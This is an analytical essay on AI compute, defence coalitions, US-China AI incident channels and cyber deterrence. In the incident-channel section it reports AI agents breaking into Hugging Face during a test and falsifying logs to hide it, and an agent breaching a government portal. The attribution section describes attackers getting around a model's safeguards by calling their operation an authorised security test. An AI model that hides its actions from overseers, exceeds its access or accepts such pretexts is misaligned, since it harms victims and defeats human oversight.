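Companies have sometimes helped foreign defenders without being ordered to. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Amazon helped the Ukrainian government copy its data to servers abroad, and Microsoft provided free cloud services. Neither company had to give up much of its capacity, though, and neither is obliged to do the same for the next country that is attacked.

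Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the American president can require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers. No president is known to have used the act to take over a large block of AI compute, and companies would probably challenge such an order in court.

A dispute in early 2026 shows that even an American company and its own government can fail to agree on how AI should be used, with each believing that it is the responsible one. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries.

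Britain and Japan can regulate data centres on their own territory, but they cannot order Google to use chips in Iowa to defend them. American help can also stop suddenly. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week while it pressed the Ukrainian government to negotiate.

### How much compute is left if a member stays out

The table shows the share of the world's AI compute that everyone else would hold if one member stayed out of the coalition. It uses the ownership figures for the end of 2025 and Epoch's count by location.

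| Who stays out | Left, by owner | Left, by location |
|---|---|---|
| China | about 95% | about 90% |
| The five American companies | 29% | no figure |
| The United States | less than 29% | 28% |
| The United States and China | less than 24% | 18% |

A coalition without China would still hold at least nine-tenths of the compute, so Barak's majority does not need China. No majority is possible without the United States, because the remaining countries would have 28%, and more than a third of that is in China.

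Allies add surprisingly little compute to what the United States already has. With k at 1, the United States alone can withstand a Chinese attack fraction up to 7.2 times its own defence fraction. If every country except China joined and devoted the same fraction to defence, the limit would rise to

90 / 10 = 9 times

Even that gain of a quarter is partly illusory, because American companies own many of the data centres in allied countries.

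Allies are more useful for help that chips can't provide. Spanish police could detain a man who helped run LockBit's servers, and in 2025 Thailand cut electricity to scam compounds across its border with Myanmar. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that China needs to produce advanced chips. A foreign ministry under attack has the logs that show how the intruder got in.

### Existing alliances and restricted AI models

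No existing organisation was set up to direct AI compute towards defence. The closest candidates are two government groups that work on cyber security, a group that works on supply chains, and the programmes through which AI companies give selected defenders their strongest models.

| Group | Members | What it can do | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | share secret intelligence, issue joint warnings | all other states, though some receive part of the intelligence |
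| Counter Ransomware Initiative | 68 in 2024, including Interpol | coordinate investigations, make voluntary pledges | Russia and China |
| Pax Silica | 24 countries in June 2026 | coordinate supply chains and technology controls | China |
| Claude Mythos Preview programme | 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations at launch | search software for flaws with an unreleased model | the public and Chinese-controlled companies |
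| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions | a small group of testers | use abilities that the public version refuses to provide | everyone else |

The **Five Eyes** alliance grew out of a 1946 agreement between American and British codebreakers. Its agencies share intercepted communications, which makes it the best of these groups at identifying who is behind an attack. In May 2023 the five countries jointly exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American infrastructure, and explained how network operators could detect it. But they could only advise the operators, most of which are private companies.

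The Counter Ransomware Initiative has far more members and asks less of them. The United States started it in 2021 with about 30 countries and did not invite Russia. In 2023 most of its members declared that their national governments should not pay ransoms. The declaration does not bind companies, which make most of the payments, so it probably explains little of the recent fall in the share of victims who pay. Russia's absence weakens a group meant to fight gangs that operate from Russia, but including Russia would mean sharing investigations with a government that protects some of the suspects.

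Pax Silica is the group most concerned with compute. The United States announced it in December 2025 to secure the supply of silicon, other minerals and chips, as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains. Its projects in June 2026 included $50 million for a logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University and an economic zone in the Philippines, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026).

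On 15 November ten of the participants also signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and proposed five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI. The declaration does not commit anyone to supply compute or to help a member under attack. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them, did not sign.

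Singapore did not gain much trust by signing either. HeadTopics reported that the American chip rule announced the next day requires licences for shipments to Singapore but exempts American companies. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips in more easily than a local one.

AI companies choose the members of the last two groups. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

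All 11 partners are based in the United States. People everywhere use their software and can install their fixes, but a partner has no duty to search software that only a Kenyan bank or an Indonesian ministry uses. OpenAI is also selective about who can use GPT-6 Astra. It rates the model's cyber abilities as "critical", the highest level in its risk framework, and has promised wider access later. Both companies also let Britain's AI Security Institute test these models, so an allied government can at least learn what they can do.

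### The Chinese view of the coalition

Beijing regards these groups as a bloc directed against it. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to China's science ministry, accused the declaration's signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security. It described the declaration as an attempt to politicise and blockade the AI supply chain.

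Chinese authorities also accuse the United States of the kind of attacks the coalition is supposed to prevent. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three people on a wanted list, saying they worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, and had attacked the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. According to the ministry, the NSA began in 2022 by exploiting flaws in the phones of the center's staff and later used 42 specialised hacking tools.

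Outsiders have not been able to confirm these particular accusations, but the general claim that the United States hacks China is much better supported. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency had broken into Huawei's servers. Britain and Australia also acknowledge that they conduct offensive cyber operations. American accusations against China often rest on secret evidence too, so a neutral country has to decide which government to believe.

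To a Chinese planner, the United States is the attacker, and it has most of the compute. If all other countries joined it, China would be defending against 9 times its own compute instead of 7.2 times. Each country that joins adds to China's disadvantage, even if it joins only to protect itself, because chips used for defense can also run an attack.

American officials have done little to correct this impression. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He had returned from a summit in China that week. If the defence depends on American laboratories staying ahead of China, China can't be part of the defending majority.

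Excluding China doesn't prove that the coalition's purpose is hostile, because the record of Chinese state espionage gives other governments good reason to keep their most capable models and their investigations away from Beijing. There is a stronger objection to calling the members "responsible". The existing groups admit governments friendly to Washington, including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which do not obviously meet Barak's hope for entities responsive to the will of the people.

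### Scam compounds

China and the United States want to close the scam compounds, whose operators steal from citizens of both countries. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that cooperation against telecoms and online fraud had produced good results and could go deeper, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

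The case of Chen Zhi, the Prince Group's founder, shows that the United States and China can share an interest in acting against a suspect without trusting each other enough to run a single case. American prosecutors had charged him, but Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. The United States has his bitcoins, and China's national computer virus centre has published a report suggesting that American state hackers stole them in 2020.

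Their priorities also differ. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued in 2025 that China had cracked down mainly on compounds that robbed Chinese citizens. This gave gangs a reason to target Americans instead. The commission tends to be critical of Beijing, but the incentive is real. A coalition against the compounds will work better if its members measure losses in every country.

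### The UN cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could give such cooperation a legal basis that covers nearly every country. Its members must outlaw hacking and online fraud, preserve electronic evidence for each other and keep a contact point open day and night. More than 70 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia and Britain, but the United States did not. It takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it.

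These provisions could be a real help against a scam compound in a country with weak laws and few trained police. They would do much less about the ransomware leaders whom Russia leaves alone. Russia, which first proposed the convention, does not extradite its citizens. The convention allows this, and only requires a state that refuses on those grounds to pass the case to its own prosecutors if the other country asks. Russian prosecutors could accept the case against a wanted gang leader and then decide that the evidence is too weak.

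Technology companies and human rights groups have a different objection. Governments can use the convention to request electronic evidence about any crime that carries at least four years in prison, and in some countries that includes criticizing the rulers. A state may refuse requests it considers political, but the companies fear they will have to hand over data in secret. The convention's broad scope makes it attractive against fraud but also helps repressive governments, which is one reason to doubt that the American companies with most of the compute would support it willingly.

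### China's proposals for AI cooperation

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that China supports the United Nations as the main channel of AI governance but is also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, which had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States.

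These proposals appeal to countries that the American programmes leave out. A ministry that cannot get Claude Mythos Preview can download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to check its own software. But hackers can download the same model, and none of the proposals would require a government to arrest hackers or restrain its own. The proposals could make weak defenders somewhat stronger, but they would not create a coalition against any particular attacker.

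### The US–China AI incident channel

The most direct test of cooperation is the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue on AI that month, at trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said before the summit that the risks under discussion included uncontrolled AI agents and cyber attacks by non-state groups, neither of which is an attack by a government (Arab 48, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق*, 2026).

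AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

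Recent accidents explain why both governments wanted a channel. In July, during a test, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia, an American ally, could ask for an explanation. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing might have taken the intrusion from an American company's servers for an American attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an attack was not deliberate.

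These agents also ran on compute that counts as the defenders' under the majority argument. The developer of a runaway system would be the first to respond, and the foreign government would depend on what the developer and Washington told it.

The September announcements did not define an incident or name the officials who would answer a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely trigger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

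The channel is much easier to use for accidents. A government that reports an accident can get help and avoid retaliation. One that receives a complaint about its own hackers will probably deny everything, as it would without a channel. Reporting an accident still has a drawback, because it reveals what a country's most advanced systems can do and how its companies lost control of them. A government might also describe a deliberate operation as an accident, so the other side would want logs or other evidence, which companies and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to share.

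The two sides had promised another exchange in November. At the Shenzhen summit that month, Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account includes Xi's general remark about human control but not the military agreement, so China may regard the agreement as less of a commitment than Bessent does.

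By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or an operating procedure for the channel. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), but the published account does not mention AI. The leaders' conversation may count as the promised exchange. If so, the channel is still an agreement in principle, and nobody can yet tell whether it would work in an emergency.

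Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes both countries reluctant to share anything useful.

### Which threats could unite a broad coalition

A broad coalition is most plausible against a runaway AI agent, because no government gains from an agent that nobody controls. Governments would probably cooperate by sharing warnings and technical details and by asking for particular servers to be shut down. China and the United States could do all of this without pooling any compute. Cooperation would become harder if one of them thought it could capture the agent and use it.

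Scam compounds are a second case. Their main protectors are local officials and armed groups in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia. These countries are vulnerable to pressure from China, the United States and their neighbours. Acting against the compounds mostly means arresting people, investigating finances and rescuing captive workers. China's participation matters more here than you would expect from its 10% share of the world's compute, because it has influence over local authorities that the United States lacks.

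A coalition against ransomware can include most of the world but probably not Russia. The gangs' leaders would stay out of the coalition's reach, so its members would have to rely on reducing the gangs' income and repairing their own networks.

The response to North Korean theft shows how a broad coalition can shrink into a bloc. For 15 years, a panel of UN experts monitored the sanctions against North Korea and published evidence of its hacking. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, vetoed the panel's renewal. The United States and ten allies set up their own monitoring team later that year. The team can still investigate, but its findings lack the Security Council's authority, and it has less influence than the panel had over the Chinese launderers who handle much of the stolen money.

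The defending majority against espionage and sabotage by the Chinese or Russian state can realistically be only a bloc, since neither government will help stop its own hackers. The Five Eyes can share intelligence, Pax Silica can help limit China's supply of chips, and American AI companies can give friendly defenders their best models first. All three depend on Washington, so a country outside the bloc can't count on their help, even if Chinese or Russian hackers are already in its networks. If the hackers are American, that country would need help from Beijing or have to defend itself.

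## Whether defence against a state comes down to deterrence

An American-led bloc can hold most of the world's AI compute and still be unable to arrest a Chinese intelligence officer or shut down a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Because it can't disarm a state like China, it has to make attacks fail or give the Chinese government reasons not to order them. Such reasons may already protect power grids and water systems, which great powers have broken into in each other's countries but hardly ever sabotaged. Deterrence has done little to stop espionage.

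### Why a lead in compute may matter little

The first argument for relying on deterrence is that an ordinary intrusion needs very few of the two million or so chips that China has. China's hackers would still have all they need if the United States doubled its compute. In RAND's *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), the defence analyst Martin Libicki concluded that a victim could not disarm its attackers by hacking them back "in a world of cheap computing, ubiquitous networking, and hackers who could be anywhere".

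A state also has more to lose than a gang or a rogue agent. If China shut down American power stations, it would risk sanctions, lost trade and possibly war. Barak's inequality is about whether an attack would succeed, but a government also weighs what happens afterwards. In simple terms, an attack is worthwhile if

chance of success × gain > cost of the attack + chance of punishment × penalty

Suppose, for illustration, that the gain is worth 100 to the attacker, the chance of success is 50%, the attack costs 10, and the attacker faces a 20% chance of a penalty worth 100. The expected gain is 50 and the expected cost is 10 + 20 = 30, so the attack is worthwhile for the attacker. The victim could discourage it by cutting the chance of success below 30% or by raising the chance of punishment above 40%. The victim can use compute to lower the chance of success, but punishment depends mostly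 on evidence, political will and what the two countries want from each other.

### Denial, punishment, entanglement and norms

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them believe they would lose more than they would gain. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, argues that the Cold War gives people a misleading picture of deterrence, because nuclear deterrence has to prevent every attack. He thinks most cyber attacks are more like crime, which governments find worth deterring even though they can't prevent all of it.

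He describes four means of discouraging attacks:

| Means | Why the attacker holds back | Must the victim know who attacked? | What compute adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | it fears the response | yes | some help with the investigation |
| Denial | it expects to fail or to gain little | no | repairs, detection and recovery |
| Entanglement | it would harm itself | no | very little |
| Norms | it would lose standing | to some extent | some help with the investigation |

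Deterrence by punishment can rely on criminal charges, sanctions or military force rather than a cyber attack in return. It doesn't require proof that would satisfy a court, because the attacker knows what it did and can't be sure how much its victim has discovered. The victim's public and allies are harder to convince. When the United States blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures, many technical experts were sceptical until a leak suggested that American spies had access to North Korean networks. The leak made the accusation more convincing but exposed a valuable source.

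Deterrence by denial works even when the attacker is unknown. It includes resilience, the ability to keep working during an attack and recover quickly. Nye suggests Japan might have judged the attack on Pearl Harbor differently if it had understood how well the United States would recover. But he expects a major power's intelligence agencies to get through most defences.

Entanglement means that an attack would damage the attacker's own interests even if nobody retaliated. In 2009 the Chinese army urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank warned that the sale would hurt China too, and the government took the bank's advice. China would likewise lose customers if it caused a blackout in the United States. North Korea trades so little that entanglement gives it little reason to hold back.

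Norms are hard to apply to hacking tools because a single line of code can separate a weapon from a harmless program, and no inspector could verify that a country has no hidden copies. Nye therefore favours a taboo on attacking certain targets. In July 2015 a UN expert group that included the United States, Russia and China recommended that states not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The recommendation covers damage, but a state can break into a power company and wait without damaging anything.

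### Libicki's doubts about retaliation

A state will find it difficult to threaten cyber retaliation so severe that no government would risk it. A nuclear power knows roughly what its thousandth bomb would do, but a cyber attack may fail because the target has changed its software. A successful attack reveals the flaw it exploited, and RAND's study notes that the victim can then repair that flaw, so the next attack may be weaker.

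Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, adds that a threatened reprisal has to be harsh enough that the attacker won't simply accept it, but not so harsh that the attacker doubts it would be carried out for fear of starting a larger fight. Cyber reprisals are hard to calibrate this way because nobody can predict their effects. A leader who is considering aggression is probably already an optimist, who will assume that an uncertain reprisal will do little harm.

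Having more ways to retaliate can weaken deterrence. If the United States emphasises its ability to hack back, a rival may conclude that harsher retaliation has become less likely. The United States has also endorsed the norm against attacking critical infrastructure in peacetime, which rules out many of the attacks that would hurt a rival most.

AI could reduce one of these problems. A state that can easily find new flaws could replace each one its victim repairs and so repeat its attacks. Searching for flaws can use large amounts of compute, so a lead in chips might make American threats more credible. Using the lead this way would also look to China like preparation for an attack.

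### Persistent engagement

In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2017) argue against trying to deter most cyber operations. Deterrence succeeds when the other side does nothing, but states' networks are always connected and their hackers are always at work. They want the United States to compete continuously instead of waiting for an attack that crosses a line. In practice this can mean watching foreign hackers on their own servers, disrupting their operations and publishing their tools. IDA, the defence research institute where Fischerkeller works, contrasts this constant contact with threats to use force, and suggests it could also help define responsible behaviour.

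The two authors wrote *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) with Emily Goldman. According to a review in War on the Rocks, the book argues that continuous competition produces an unspoken understanding of what each side will tolerate. The strategist Herman Kahn called a similar understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union an "agreed battle".

The disagreement with deterrence theorists is narrower than the 2017 article's title suggests. In *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, Fischerkeller recommends using deterrence and defence alongside persistent operations. In The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, Nye describes persistent engagement as a way to reinforce deterrence by raising attackers' costs. Both sides accept that threats may prevent attacks on the scale of war. They disagree mainly about whether threats can do much to prevent smaller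 attacks.

Persistent engagement is risky because the other side can't tell a defender who has entered its network to watch hackers from an attacker who is preparing sabotage, so it may retaliate or place its own software in the defender's networks. The United States has had trouble telling the two apart in its own networks since it discovered the Chinese group Volt Typhoon.

### Volt Typhoon's access to American infrastructure

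In its report on 2025, the security company Dragos said that a group closely linked to Volt Typhoon had broken into American electric, oil and gas companies and reached the systems that control their industrial processes. Dragos's chief executive told reporters that the group took nothing useful as intellectual property, according to an article reposted by SoylentNews. He concluded that the group was there to cause disruption later. An official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA similarly said that Chinese-affiliated hackers want to disrupt critical functions "at a future time of their choosing", according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*.

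In December 2023 the FBI disrupted the KV botnet, a collection of hacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide where its attacks came from. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes another network, which the group had started before the FBI's operation and used more heavily afterwards. Few people knew about this network, so the move to it at least partly explains why the group seemed to pause for about eight months. Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) reported that the group set up new servers soon after the disruption, but that researchers saw no traffic move across them until September 2024.

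Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, discovered the Silent Train network and published its findings in October 2026. Connections start on rented servers outside the United States and pass through a chain of hacked home routers and office equipment. The operators used many of these devices for a single session and then restored them to their original state. Volt Typhoon reserved Silent Train for its most sensitive work and often used it to attack the software that companies use to manage many machines at once. Someone who controls such software doesn't have to move through the victim's network one computer at a time. In several cases the group also erased or altered the logs.

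The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that Lumen's researchers have notified hundreds of victims. Most targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, concentrated heavily in Hawaii, California and Texas. Lumen thinks Volt Typhoon wanted to be able to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific, where the United States might fight China over Taiwan. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who said that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected.

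Threats have not kept Volt Typhoon out of American networks. They may still have kept it from using its access to cause damage, since no American blackout has been publicly linked to the group. China may also regard the access as a deterrent. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks about the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, which the Americans present took as an admission and a warning about Taiwan. But a threat works only if the other side knows about it, and the group's effort to hide suggests that it mainly wants to keep its access until a war.

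### Salt Typhoon and the sanctions that Washington dropped

American officials attribute Salt Typhoon, a separate espionage campaign, to China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers broke into Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, recorded calls of very senior American politicians and spent almost a year in the networks of the National Guard, a state-based military reserve. The FBI counted victims in more than 80 countries in an advisory, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. In December 2025 investigators found that the hackers had also reached email systems used by staff of four committees in the House of Representatives, though it was unclear whether they had read the messages.

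The US Treasury planned that month to sanction Chinese intelligence bodies over the campaign. It dropped the plan because officials feared harming the truce that Trump and Xi had reached in October, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Singh (2026), in *US Congress email breach linked to China's 'Salt Typhoon' spy campaign*. China denies responsibility. Economic ties, which Nye expected to restrain the attacker, in this case discouraged the US from retaliating.

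Threats to punish espionage are also hard to make credible because the United States itself spies on foreign telecoms networks. Removing the spies' access would be more useful but is slow. Singh reports that American telecoms companies have put off improving their defences because of the cost. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a congressional inquiry into three Chinese state-owned companies that kept equipment and data-centre space in the United States despite federal restrictions. One of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

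### Why destructive attacks are rare

People have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s, but very little of the destruction they feared has happened, as the Cato Institute points out. The known cases are mostly attacks on weaker countries, such as the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and a 2015 attack that cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for three to six hours. Russia's attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025 is a worrying exception because Poland is in NATO, though the attack failed.

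Deterrence is one explanation for why states spy constantly but rarely commit sabotage. This pattern fits well with the political scientist Jon Lindsay's claim, quoted by Nye, that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". But a state that has broken into a power company may instead be saving its access for a war, since using it in an attack would reveal it. Great powers may also have reached the kind of unspoken understanding that persistent-engagement theorists describe.

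In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argues for a different reason, that hackers face a trade-off among speed, intensity and control. They depend on flaws in systems that someone else designed and can change, so it takes time to learn how to produce a particular effect. If they hurry or try to do more damage, they are more likely to be discovered or to cause something they didn't intend. NotPetya, malware that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, did enormous damage but spread around the world and infected Russian companies. Russia has little reason to fear Ukrainian retaliation for a cyber attack while it is bombing Ukrainian power stations, yet its missiles have done far more harm to the grid than its hackers. This is good evidence that the difficulty of cyber attacks explains much of the restraint.

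AI's effect on the risk of sabotage depends on why states have held back so far. Better hacking tools don't remove the fear of punishment or the need for each other's trade. But if states hold back because sabotage is slow and unpredictable, AI agents that can study an unfamiliar control system quickly may remove the main obstacle. The record doesn't show how much each of these reasons has contributed, so it is risky to credit deterrence with all of the peace so far.

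### How AI affects attribution

Investigators often identify attackers by their tools and habits. ARTEX and DeepSeek make this harder because Chinese espionage groups, North Korean hackers and ordinary thieves can all use the same software. Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that AI changes who can see the attacker, because Chinese developers, unlike some American ones, don't report misuse of their models.

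Deterrence is difficult because a government can hardly punish an attack that it can't publicly attribute to anyone. In the July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government, the attackers got around the AI model's safeguards by describing the operation as an authorised security test. After stealing personnel records, their agents turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan has not named a culprit.

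Attribution was unreliable before AI. Many people blamed Russia for a large theft of data from the bank JPMorgan until the US Justice Department traced it to a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. After the attack on Poland's grid, Britain and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's FSB, while Dragos blamed a group that overlaps with hackers from the GRU, another Russian agency. This disagreement matters more for deciding which officers to sanction than for deciding which country to blame.

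Even when attackers use shared AI tools, their choice of victims, their timing, intercepted messages and human informants can all point to a government. American agencies identified Volt Typhoon as Chinese even though it relied mostly on ordinary administrative tools and other people's routers. Many intelligence agencies would investigate a campaign large enough to bring two great powers close to war, so AI will probably do more to obscure who is behind small intrusions than who is behind a campaign of that size.

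### Speed, mistakes and cheaper attacks

A victim often can't tell what an intrusion is for. The same access can serve espionage or sabotage, and a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something larger or an accident. AI agents leave victims less time to find out. ShinyHunters affiliates took about three hours to turn one stolen credential into control of a company's cloud, while an investigation can take weeks. If the intruder is in an air-defence network during a crisis, a commander may have to decide how to respond before anyone knows who is behind it.

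RAND's study lists errors and rogue operators among the possible reasons for an attack. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is a new source of error, and the US–China incident channel might help with such cases if the two governments make it work.

AI also changes the balance in the earlier example by making attacks cheaper. Suppose it lowers the cost of the attack from 10 to 1, and confusion about the attacker halves the chance of punishment to 10%. The expected cost falls from 30 to

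1 + 0.10 × 100 = 11

The defender now has to cut the chance of success below 11% to make the attack not worth attempting. Espionage against hundreds of organisations becomes attractive even if most attempts fail.

### Sabotage of rival data centres

A state that can't match a rival's AI might try to damage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no great power could accept a rival's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeded and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, first with covert cyber attacks that degrade a training run and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. A government that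 expects this has less reason to start such a project.

The paper argues that this situation already exists. To keep it stable, it recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough to know that no secret bid for dominance is under way. Governments have considered preventive attacks before. In the early 1960s, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but didn't go ahead.

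The sabotage threatened under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is practical, since the largest AI data centres are easy to find and depend on power and cooling equipment that an attacker could damage. But a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. A rival might mistake a commercial training run for a bid for dominance, or miss a breakthrough that came from better algorithms on fewer chips. States would also have to agree on how much progress is too much, and each has an interest in setting the limit just above its own level.

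The threat may also be too weak or too drastic to fall within Libicki's effective range. A cyber attack on a training run might only delay it, because developers save copies of a model as they train it. A missile strike on a data centre in Tennessee would do more lasting damage, but it would be an act of war against a nuclear power. A government that doubted the threat would continue its project, while a government that took it seriously might hide its data centres, spread them out or strike its rival's first.

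MAIM would not protect against ordinary hacking even if it worked as intended. Huawei's site at Horinger holds only about 4% of China's AI compute, so destroying it would leave most of that compute intact. If a rival destroyed 99% of China's chips, the remaining 20,000 could still run more than 1,600 campaigns of Vapor Panda's size at once, at a dozen chips each. Sabotage might stop a state from training the most advanced model, but the state's hackers would still have enough chips to run their attacks.

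### Attackers that are hard to deter

Criminal gangs have no cities or trade for a foreign government to threaten. Their members fear prison, but the risk is small in a safe haven. Nye expects denial to work better, because a criminal who needs more time and money for each victim may look for other work. Governments can make attacks slower and more expensive by attacking the services that gangs buy. In May 2026 European and North American police shut down First VPN, which had helped ransomware groups hide their location. The United States then sanctioned its Ukrainian administrator and a Belarusian who sold software for disguising malware, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026). First VPN had operated for about twelve years before the police stopped it, and its customers can move to a competitor.

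A government that shelters hackers can deny any connection with them. Retaliation might push it to arrest them or to protect them more, and according to RAND's study, the outcome is hard to predict. Sanctions on individual hackers and their protectors are safer because they don't depend on proving that the government gave an order. Such sanctions also had some effect on Evil Corp.

Most intrusions by states are too small to justify a serious response. A government that promises to punish every intrusion will soon break its promise. If it sets a threshold instead, attackers can stay below it and still cause a large loss through hundreds of small thefts. AI will make this strategy easier. Persistent engagement, in which a government tries to disrupt each operation, suits these cases better than threats do, because the government doesn't first have to prove that the operation was serious enough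 to punish.

### What sanctions, indictments and disruptions achieved

| Action | Target | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Charges against five Chinese army officers, 2014, and a threat of sanctions, 2015 | theft of trade secrets | Xi agreed to a ban on commercial cyber theft |
| Warning to Russia by hotline, 2016 | interference in the US election | hacking seemed to slow, but critics said Russia had already got what it wanted |
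| Removal of the KV botnet, December 2023 | Volt Typhoon | the group made more use of Silent Train |
| Removal of a botnet, September 2024, and sanctions, January 2025 | Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese contractor | some of its hacking tools were still online in 2026 |
| Planned sanctions, December 2025 | Salt Typhoon | the United States dropped them |
| Seizure of three domains, August 2026 | QTFY, a Chinese contractor group | too early to tell |

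The 2015 agreement is the best evidence that pressure can change a great power's behaviour. China first responded to the charges by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. The United States then threatened sanctions shortly before a summit, and Xi accepted the American distinction between stealing secrets for companies and ordinary spying. Press reports in 2016 described a decline in Chinese hacking of American companies. But the decline may also have reflected Xi's reorganisation of the army or a switch to methods that were harder to detect, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The demand was also unusually narrow. It left China free to spy on governments, which made it easier for Xi to accept than a demand to give up espionage altogether.

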